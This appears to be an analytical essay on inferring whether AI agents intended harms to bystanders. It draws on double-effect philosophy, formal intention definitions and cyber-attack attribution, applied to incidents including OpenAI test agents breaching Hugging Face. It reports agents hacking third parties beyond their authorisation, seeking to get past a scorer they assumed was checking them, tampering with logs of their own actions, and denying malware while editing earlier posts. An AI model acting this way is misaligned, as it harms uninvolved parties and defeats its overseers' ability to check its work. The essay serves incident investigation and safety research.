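Philosophers use such pairs to argue about the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy. Under the doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. An investigator can use the distinction between means and side effects without deciding whether the doctrine is right.

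### Three marks of an intended outcome

Terror Bomber does three things about the children's deaths that Strategic Bomber does not. Di Nucci quotes Bratman's examples of each in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber works out how to cause the deaths, such as what time of day to attack and which bombs to use. He rejects plans that would prevent them, such as a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. He also adjusts what he does to make sure the deaths occur. If he learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he tries to follow them there, while Strategic Bomber would fly on to the plant.

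Each mark gives a prediction about an agent's log. If an agent infects a stranger's machine as a means, the log should show it working on that infection in particular. The log should also show the agent rejecting an otherwise good option, such as a private route that delivers the software only to the intended machine, because that option would spare the stranger. If the infection fails, the log should show the agent trying again or looking for a substitute. If the infection is only a side effect, the agent has no reason to do any of this, and the log should show its effort going into something else.

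By these criteria, publishing the package was clearly part of Mythos 5's plan, because the agent struggled for a long time to get a registry account. Anthropic describes no similar effort to reach the 15 systems that installed the package, but when the agent used one vendor's leaked credentials, it was directing its work at that vendor.

The three marks are easiest to find when the harm is hard to bring about. An agent can delete an account with a single command, without planning, comparing options or trying again, so finding none of the marks in the log of Opus 4.7's deletion of a user would prove little.

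Even clear marks show only what the agent planned on that occasion. Bratman notes that the two pilots may differ only in the options they had, and that Strategic Bomber might well have bombed the school if that had been his only way to weaken the enemy. Di Nucci extends the point to beliefs, suggesting that perhaps Strategic Bomber would have chosen the school had he thought that killing children would work. A developer therefore shouldn't infer from a harm's being a side effect that the same model would hold back if harming a bystander were the only way to get the flag. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after its attacks on the intended target had failed.

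Investigators also have to check whether their disapproval of an intrusion is affecting their judgment of intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone may say that a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one does not intend the one death, but that a bystander who diverts it onto one person to spare a rare wildflower does, even though the death plays the same part in both plans. Similarly, an investigator who is appalled by an intrusion is likely to find more intention in it than one who blames the tester.

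### Using a victim and removing an obstacle

A harm can serve a plan by making use of the victim or by removing them as an obstacle. A robber who forces a bank clerk to open the safe needs the clerk for the robbery to succeed, whereas a robber who locks the night watchman in a cupboard would find the robbery easier if the watchman weren't there. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, draws this distinction within a wider category he calls direct agency. An agent harms someone directly if it deliberately involves them in something to further its purpose through that involvement, and they are harmed as a result. Quinn thinks such harm is harder to justify because of the presumption that the victim "is available for one's purposes".

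An investigator can ask how the plan would have gone without the bystander. Without the security vendor, Mythos 5 would have had no leaked credentials to follow, so the vendor was a means. In the AISI incident, the member of the public who warned that the code was malware was an obstacle, because without that warning the agent would have had no reason to deny it and edit its earlier posts. Going by the published account, the 14 other systems that installed Mythos 5's package were neither a means nor an obstacle, because the plan would have run the same way without them.

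The maintainers of the software project are harder to classify. They were an obstacle to the change the agent wanted to make, but the agent also tried to use them by winning approval that only they could give. The deception is a means under both descriptions, but the two suggest different evidence. An agent that uses people looks for what they have or can do, while an agent that sees them as an obstacle looks for ways around them and stops if they are no longer in the way.

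### How narrowly to describe a means

Philosophers disagree about how much of Terror Bomber's conduct is a means to his end. Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over, since his plan would still work if they then came back to life. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what it believes to be minimally necessary for its end. Hardly any harm would then count as intended, because plans rarely strictly require a person to suffer.

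A lawyer defending an agent could make the same argument. Opus 4.7 needed to find a name among the users of a chat application. It did not need the company's records to lose their confidentiality, so on the narrow conception that loss was a side effect of reading them.

The natural reply is that some harms are too close to the means to be separated from it. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of cave explorers trapped by rising floodwater behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. If they used dynamite to clear the exit, they might plead that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought the plea ridiculous but admitted that it is hard to say how close is close enough. McMahan shows that a generous standard of closeness also causes problems. Many defenders of double effect hold that someone who stops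 an attacker with a flame-thrower may intend only to incapacitate him, but a standard that counts Terror Bomber's killings as intended would probably count this killing as intended too.

Quinn's definition of direct agency was meant to avoid the closeness problem. Under it, whether Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths no longer matters, because he intends to hit them with explosives and they die of it. Fischer and his co-authors object that the definition is too broad. In their example, Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. Jack meets Quinn's definition, yet nobody would say that he aimed at anything like Sam's death. If Quinn required that the harm come from the very aspect that served the agent's purpose, the definition would no longer cover Jack, but it would no longer cover Terror Bomber either, because his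 purpose was served by the children seeming dead. The Stanford entry concludes that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged.

In McMahan's own counterexample, a man sends his wealthy uncle out into a storm to close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. In one version, the man wants dry seats and ignores a one-in-a-million risk. In the other, he wants his inheritance and hopes for the lightning. He does and says the same things in both, so a log of his actions would not be enough to tell them apart. An investigator would also need to know whether he would still have sent his uncle out if there had been rain but no lightning.

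An investigator can work around the closeness problem by reporting separately what the plan needed from the bystander and what harm followed when the agent took it. Opus 4.7's plan needed the private records of real users, and taking them was a breach of confidentiality under any ordinary description, so the grid lists the copying of data as a means.

### The guaranteed-anyway test

The question about the uncle can be generalised to ask whether an agent would still have acted if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. If not, it acted in order to bring that outcome about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to receive it anyway. The car's destruction is a side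 effect, however clearly he foresees it, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. The test therefore leaves out what English lawyers call oblique intent.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner formalized this question mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe the world with variables, such as whether a machine is infected, and equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent has a probability for each way the world might work, and a utility function that assigns a number to each complete way things could turn out. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities.

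Let *a* be the action the agent took, and let the reference set be the alternatives with which one compares it. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if that outcome belongs to some set of outcomes *S* that meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** For at least one alternative *a′* in the reference set, the expected utility of *a* is no higher than the expected utility of *a′* with every outcome in *S* fixed at the value *a* would have given it.
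- **Minimality.** No smaller set drawn from *S* meets the sufficiency condition.

Informally, *S* is the smallest set of results that, once secured, leaves the agent with no reason to do *a*. Minimality excludes side effects; without it, one could add Alice's car to the insurance money and call both intended. It also requires that the agent preferred *a* to every alternative in the first place, because otherwise the empty set would qualify.

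This definition covers an intention to affect an outcome one way or the other, but not an intention to bring about a particular result. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. For an agent to intend a particular result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent consider that result possible and that no other result it considers possible have a higher expected utility.

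### An invented agent and its package

Suppose an agent values the flag at 10 and nothing else. It can wait, which has a utility of 0, or publish a malicious package, which subtracts 1 from its utility. Publishing is certain to infect both the intended machine and some bystanders' machines. Infecting the intended machine yields the flag with probability 0.3, and infecting the bystanders' machines yields nothing. Publishing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the agent publishes.

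If the infection of the intended machine is fixed in advance, an agent that waits gets the 0.3 chance of the flag with nothing deducted for publishing. Waiting is then worth 3 and publishing 2, so the agent would rather wait, which means it intended that infection. If the bystanders' infection is fixed instead, waiting is still worth 0 and publishing 2. The agent still publishes, so the bystanders' infection is a side effect. Fixing both infections also makes waiting the better choice, but that set fails the minimality condition because fixing the intended machine's infection is enough on its own.

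The table gives these values, along with those for a second agent that also values infecting bystanders, at 2.

| Fixed in advance | Flag only: wait | Flag only: publish | Flag and bystanders: wait | Flag and bystanders: publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Intended machine's infection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bystanders' infection | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both infections | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

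The agent that enjoys infecting bystanders still publishes if either infection is guaranteed to happen anyway, because it wants the other one too. An investigator who tested one outcome at a time would wrongly conclude that it intended neither. The agent refrains only when both infections are guaranteed, so the smallest sufficient set contains both, and it intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner built their definition around sets of outcomes for this reason. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both people sitting there dead, and he would still plant it if either one were certain to die anyway.

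An agent can value a harm without intending it. If the agent valued the bystanders' infection at only 0.5, publishing would be worth 2.5. Once the intended machine's infection was secured, the agent would wait, since waiting would be worth 3. The bystanders' infection would be a welcome side effect. In this example, it becomes part of the agent's reason for acting only when its value exceeds 1, the penalty for publishing. A mild preference for damage could therefore go unnoticed in a run where doing damage took effort. To detect it, a tester would have to offer the agent two equally good routes to the flag, one of which harms a stranger.

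Suppose the intended machine fails to produce the flag, and a bystander's machine leaks credentials to a database that offers a 0.1 chance of the flag. Entering the database has a cost of 0.2, so it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. If the agent already had the contents, it would have the same chance without the cost, worth 1, so it would have no reason to enter. It therefore entered to get the contents, and taking them is a means. Harm to the same bystander has gone from a side effect to a means within one run, although the agent's goal never changed. The earlier infection is still a side effect. Even if the agent had counted on the leak when it published, the leak would have added only 0.56 to the value of publishing (0.8 in the 70% of cases where the intended machine yields nothing), which is less than the cost of 1.

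The definition groups ends and means together as intended outcomes. To separate them, one can hold the flag fixed instead of the harm, by assuming that the agent already has the flag. The agent that values nothing else then gets 10 from waiting and 9 from publishing, so it waits. The agent that also values the bystanders' infection at 2 gets 10 from waiting and 11 from publishing, so it publishes. For that agent the harm is an end, as in the grid's example of an agent that keeps doing damage after it has the flag.

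The closeness problem remains when intention is defined mathematically. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a bystander who diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and so stops before it reaches five others. The bystander intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death if a single variable covers both. Similarly, an investigator who used separate variables for "the agent reads the records" and "the owner loses confidentiality" would find the loss unintended. The investigator therefore needs to fix the list of variables before the calculation, and a good reason to merge two of them is that the agent could not have imagined one without the other.

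### Changes by Ward and colleagues, and a test on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues found two faults in the 2018 definition of intending a particular result. Under that definition, an agent can count as intending something it has no influence over, and as not intending the result it acted to bring about. Their example is a recommendation algorithm whose goal is to keep a user watching, so it shows addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which serves that goal best, but the algorithm can't make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

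Their repair guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting is a complete assignment of the background facts that the agent doesn't control. An agent intends an outcome in a given setting if that setting belongs to a smallest set of settings and outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make some alternative at least as good as the agent's choice. Under this definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch in the settings where its videos make the difference. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. An investigator can quickly check for such a path on a causal diagram. In the package example, no arrow leads from the bystanders' infection to the flag when the agent publishes, so the agent cannot intend that infection unless it values the infection for itself.

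Applying the 2024 definition separately to each setting gives awkward results for failed plans. In the package example, waiting becomes the better choice even if the intended machine's infection is guaranteed only in the settings where it would yield the flag. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that the agent intentionally infects that machine in the 30% of cases where infection yields the flag but not in the other 70%, although its plan is the same in all of them. For plans that failed, such as Mythos 5's, the 2018 notion of intending to affect an outcome is the better guide.

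Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, because nobody can directly observe a language model's utility function. If an agent behaves differently once an outcome is guaranteed, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent always makes the best choice, however its environment changes, and departs from a default only when doing so makes it strictly better off. One of their examples is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and still ran to the right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

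The researchers then tried the method on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user medical attention. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it gave hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means.

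These tests were single exchanges with a model that current agents have long surpassed, so they are weak evidence of what an agent does in a run of a thousand actions. In one instructive failure of the test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence named the explosive, so it may have made clear to GPT-4 what the text was about, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

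Applying the test to an intrusion raises the same difficulty. Telling an agent that some strangers' machines are already infected also reveals that strangers are involved, so an agent that then stops may be reacting to that fact rather than to the guarantee.

### Scoring how close an agent came to causing the harm

A different approach needs no utilities at all. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's actual behaviour with the best and worst behaviour for bringing an event about. Let P be the probability that the event happens given how the agent behaves, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable behaviour could achieve. Their intention quotient is

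(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A quotient of 1 means the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about, and 0 means it did as much as possible to avoid it. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the scope of agency, measures how much influence the agent had. It is unrelated to the scope of a task. If the denominator is small, the quotient is weak evidence, because the agent could hardly have changed the result.

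The researchers tested their method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They decided in advance to treat an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided that the average influence was at least 0.5. Along the car's actual path the quotient was 0.73, but the influence was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the scene the quotient rose to 0.84 and the influence to 0.50, which they counted as evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. A second driving program had a quotient of 0.14. A third still had a quotient of about 0.53 after 100 versions, so its result was inconclusive.

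The quotient is misleading in the package example. Publishing raises the probability of the bystanders' infection from 0 to 1, so the agent scores a perfect 1 for a harm it doesn't care about, the same as for the infection it wants. *Towards Responsible AI* restates the measure and warns that a high value at a single point may have other explanations. An investigator would need scenarios in which the agent can cause one infection without the other. If the agent could reach the intended machine privately just as easily, and took that route, its score for the bystanders would drop to 0. If it still published, the high score would be some evidence that it wanted to infect the bystanders too.

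### What an investigator has to estimate

The invented example works because it specifies the agent's beliefs, values and options. In a real case, an investigator has to estimate all three, and a wrong estimate of one can lead to a wrong conclusion about another. In the database example, where entry carries a penalty of 0.2, entering for the flag makes sense only if the agent puts its chance of success above 2%. Suppose the true chance is 1% and the agent enters anyway. It may value breaking in for its own sake, or biased reasoning may have convinced it that the chance is 10%. Either would produce the same action, so the investigator needs separate evidence about what the agent believed.

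An agent's beliefs also determine which harms can appear in the calculation. Ward and colleagues borrow an old example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. An agent that sincerely believes a database is a prop in an exercise still uses it as a means to get the flag. But it doesn't believe the database has a real owner, so the test cannot show whether it would have acted differently if it believed there was one.

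The choice of alternative matters just as much. Suppose the agent could also have delivered its package privately to the intended machine, with an effort of 1.5, and that this option is worth 1.5 overall, compared with 2 for publishing. The agent published rather than waited in order to infect the intended machine. But private delivery would have infected the same machine, so the agent chose publishing over private delivery to save 0.5 in effort, and the strangers bore the risk. Peet (2022) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that all intentions are intentions to do one thing rather than another. An investigator should therefore name the alternative and check that the agent knew of it, since an agent can't have passed over an option that never occurred to it.

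All these definitions work best for an agent that consistently chooses actions to get what it values. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well language models fit this description. An investigator can rerun a model many times from an edited transcript to estimate what it would have done, and the spread of the results gives some idea of how consistent it is. Ward and colleagues' definition also covers only a single decision, whereas the agents of 2026 made hundreds or thousands in a run. An investigator can apply the test separately at each point where a bystander entered the plan, but has to estimate the agent's beliefs again each time, particularly if a compaction happened in between.

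## What the attribution of cyber attacks offers

Analysts of ordinary cyber attacks also have to estimate what someone believed, valued and could have done instead. They never meet the attackers, and work from the traces left on other people's machines. This work, called attribution, usually aims to find out who was responsible, and that often requires working out what the attack was for. Someone investigating an AI agent's intrusion can borrow those methods even when everyone knows whose agent it was.

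### How analysts attribute attacks by people

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. They divide it into three levels. At the technical level, analysts establish how the attack happened, such as what code ran and how it got in. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, including how its parts fitted together and how much skill and preparation it took. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Findings at one level raise questions at another. If a technician finds that an intruder copied only documents about one merger, a strategic analyst can ask who would profit from knowing its terms.

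*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Herbert Lin, 2016) separates three answers to the question of who was behind an attack: the machine it came from, the person who operated that machine, and the party ultimately responsible. An analyst may trace an attack to a computer in a dentist's office without learning who was controlling it from elsewhere. Even after identifying the operator, the analyst may not know whether a government was paying that person.

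*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz, 2013) describes each event in an intrusion by four linked features: the adversary, its capability (tools and techniques), the infrastructure it works through (such as servers and accounts), and the victim. An analyst who knows one feature can follow the links to the others, for example from a malicious program to the server it contacts, and from that server to other victims. The model also links the adversary directly to the victim through something the adversary needs and the victim can unwittingly supply, such as trade secrets or just a computer to send spam from.

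The Diamond Model distinguishes victims of interest from victims of opportunity by what the adversary would do if it lost access. It would probably not notice losing access to a victim of opportunity, or not bother to get back in. If it lost access to a victim of interest, it would notice and spend resources on regaining access to that victim or a related one. This is close to Bratman's observation that someone who intends an outcome keeps adjusting his actions to bring it about. But the distinction only shows whether the adversary wanted that particular victim, not why.

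### What two worms showed about aim

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and left nearly all of them undamaged. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its destructive part acted only if it found a specific type of industrial controller running at least 33 motor drives from two particular manufacturers at unusually high speeds. The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran fitted this description, and analysts concluded that the worm was meant to sabotage the centrifuges there.

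The plant's controllers were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to travel on other people's computers. Symantec traced thousands of infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had presumably picked as a means of reaching the plant. A home computer in Indonesia that caught the worm contributed nothing to the plan, so its infection was a side effect.

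Stuxnet's developers also limited how many machines an infected USB stick could pass the worm to, and set a date for it to stop spreading. They may have wanted to spare bystanders or to avoid attention, and the code would be the same in either case. Analysts still disagree about whether the worm's wide spread was planned or a mistake. Journalists have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. The choice of sabotage method is also open to interpretation. Ralph Langner argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly.

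NotPetya, which appeared in June 2017, had no such check. The attackers released it through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It encrypted victims' disks and demanded a ransom, but researchers at Kaspersky found that the identification code it displayed was random, so the attackers could not have used it to decrypt the disks. Most analysts concluded that the ransom demand was a disguise and that the attackers wanted to destroy data.

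The program spread through companies' internal networks regardless of country. Firms with an office in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, lost computers around the world, and a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. Anton Cherepanov of the security firm ESET found that the attackers' hidden access to M.E.Doc let them read the official registration number of each company that used it. They could have used these numbers to choose their victims, but the program they released did not check whose computer it was on.

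In 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia denied responsibility. The choice of M.E.Doc is good evidence that the attackers singled out Ukraine, but it is less clear what they expected or wanted to happen elsewhere. They may have misjudged how far the program would spread, or foreseen it and not cared, or wanted to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine. The missing check is consistent with all three explanations.

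A check on which system the code has reached, like Stuxnet's, is strong evidence that an attack was targeted, because someone had to decide what to look for and write the code. The absence of a check shows only that the attacker did not try to spare others. An investigator can look for such a check in any code an agent releases and, if there is none, ask whether the agent considered adding one.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as the victim saw it

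On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the intruder entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials, and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Staff used an AI model of their own to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events.

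The company already knew a great deal at the technical level and much at the operational level. It knew that many short-lived machines were acting together, apparently using software built for security research. It did not know who was responsible or which model was involved. It guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without restrictions, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In fact, a developer had lost control of its own test, a possibility that neither guess covered.

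OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research systems on July 19. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, OpenAI from the source of the intrusion and Hugging Face from its target. They connected their findings through shared infrastructure and stolen credentials, much as the Diamond Model recommends. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21.

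Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Much of the evidence came from some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face had recovered from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym, the security benchmark OpenAI was running, or with CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat by stealing the test solutions.

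The choice of those five datasets is strong evidence that the agents were looking for something Hugging Face held. An intruder looking for money or personal data would have had little use for them. But Hugging Face already knew what task OpenAI had given the agents when it published this interpretation. On July 16, it could say only that the intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and it offered no motive.

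### What the developer's transcripts added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days examining them on OpenAI's premises.

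ExploitGym is a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other route. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

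Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had.

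On July 9, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks, and asked the others for credentials. The next day, a second agent found working credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11, that agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and hundreds of others left their tasks to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a small part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

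The two investigations describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents looked for solutions to their tasks, as Hugging Face had inferred. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. It had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they gave:

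| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives are hard to tell apart. Even so, the transcripts allow a distinction that Hugging Face could not have drawn from its own logs, because an agent trying to copy an answer may well download the same dataset as one trying to see how a scorer grades answers.

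The transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents knew about permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, models persuaded themselves that a real system was simulated or that they had authorisation. In the grid of aim and awareness, an agent that wrote such a sentence and then took private data belongs in the cell where harm is a means and the agent's knowledge is certain.

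These findings are limited because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read, and found that it sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. Some agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions, though METR found only small, obvious tests of such tampering.

### Singled out, but harmed as a means

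The agents picked out Hugging Face by name, studied its systems and wrote code specifically for them. This makes it a targeted victim, but nothing in either company's account suggests that the agents wanted to harm it as an end in itself. If they had already known how the scorer worked and had a way past it, most would have had no reason to break in. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the software it had to attack. When its helpers found no connection, it appears to have lost interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have used up its budget.

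The agents' plan required private data from Hugging Face and enough access to reach it. Hugging Face also had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside specialists. This extra work was a side effect, because the agents had no use for it. The breach of confidentiality was a means to their goal, since they hoped to make progress by reading private files.

The Diamond Model's test gives a mixed answer. During the attack, the agents treated Hugging Face as a victim of interest, and when it rejected some of them as bots, they looked for workarounds. But when it locked the remaining agents out on July 13, some of those that noticed decided to wait, and one told the board that its route no longer worked. By then a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running, and the rest had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. An agent can lose interest in a victim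 within days if something else looks more useful for the task.

Hugging Face was one of several bystanders. The agents took over a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They also stored files in someone else's account on a service that OpenAI does not name. Both look like victims of opportunity, because any well-connected machine or storage account would have served the same purpose. The agents still used them as a means, and an investigator who looked only for victims of interest would have missed them.

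### When the open question is why

Rid and Buchanan's levels still apply when the attacker is an agent, but the motive becomes harder to establish than who was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face established whose agents were responsible within a day of comparing notes. Finding out why the agents had done it took much longer, and METR and OpenAI still don't fully agree on the reason. Lin's three parties are also easy to identify here. The attack came from rented and hijacked machines, the operators were agents, and the responsible party was the company running the test.

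In attacks by people, analysts often infer the motive from the culprit's identity. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and says this would be an international crisis. The technical record would be the same, but many people would read a hostile purpose into it. Inferring motive from identity can also lead people to wrongly assume a harmless purpose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after the announcement that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He is probably right about the company, but its good faith is not evidence of what its agents were trying to do.

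Several of the clues that analysts use for human attackers also apply to AI agents. The choice of victim is perhaps the most useful, particularly if the investigator knows the agent's task and can ask what this bystander had that the task required. Tailored code, which works only on one company's systems, shows that the agent knew which company it was targeting. It is weaker evidence of how much the agent wanted to get in, because an agent might take only minutes to write code that would take a human team weeks.

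Effort should be discounted in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. A human intruder who persisted through so many failures would have to want something badly, but agents can easily try many routes and quickly replace the ones that fail. What an agent gave up is the better measure. Some agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, which is stronger evidence of commitment to the shared project than any number of failed commands.

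An intruder's actions after it gains access can rule out some aims. One agent found a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It held back because this was not part of its task and posed what it saw as huge ethical risks, though it went on using stolen credentials for other purposes. An agent that wanted to do damage could have taken this opportunity. Other agents collected source code and keys to the company's internal messaging system, which in a human intruder would suggest espionage or blackmail. Going by METR's labels, many agents just wanted credentials and infrastructure that might be useful, so an investigator shouldn't assume a hidden goal behind every unneeded item they took.

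Other clues, such as an attacker's past interests, are much weaker for agents. A spy agency's interests are stable, so analysts can compare a new attack with its earlier ones. An agent's immediate goal comes from its task, and the next copy of the same model may have a different goal. The model's habits may last longer. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

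Working hours don't help classify an AI agent's intrusion either. Analysts have used them to guess a human group's time zone, and a human intruder may prefer a weekend because fewer defenders are on duty. But the agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend because OpenAI had restarted its tests on July 7 and given many agents budgets that lasted for days. Activity fell sharply early on July 12, when many runs ended at once, apparently because something outside the agents had stopped them.

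When human attackers reuse an unusual tool, it suggests that the same group is at work. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents used tools they copied from the message board, whatever their task was. On July 19, agents based on a different OpenAI model found code and key material that the earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. The shared tools prove that the agents had contact, but not that they had the same aim.

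### Human direction and the agent's own choice

A person may be directing an attack that an agent carries out. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a human attacker who used coding agents. Analysts reconstructed the campaign from the agents' recovered session logs. The attacker seems to have left much of the campaign's structure and technical work to the agents. Human direction is therefore a matter of degree, since a person can choose the victim and the purpose while the agent chooses nearly every step.

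To separate the two, an investigator can look in the transcript for where each important decision first appears. If a human instruction names the victim, the person chose the victim. If the name first appears in the agent's reasoning, after the agent has failed at something else, the agent probably made the choice. The investigator should also check the method and the decision to continue after a warning in this way, because a person may have approved one of these decisions and not the others. Knowing whether anyone was watching and could have intervened also helps.

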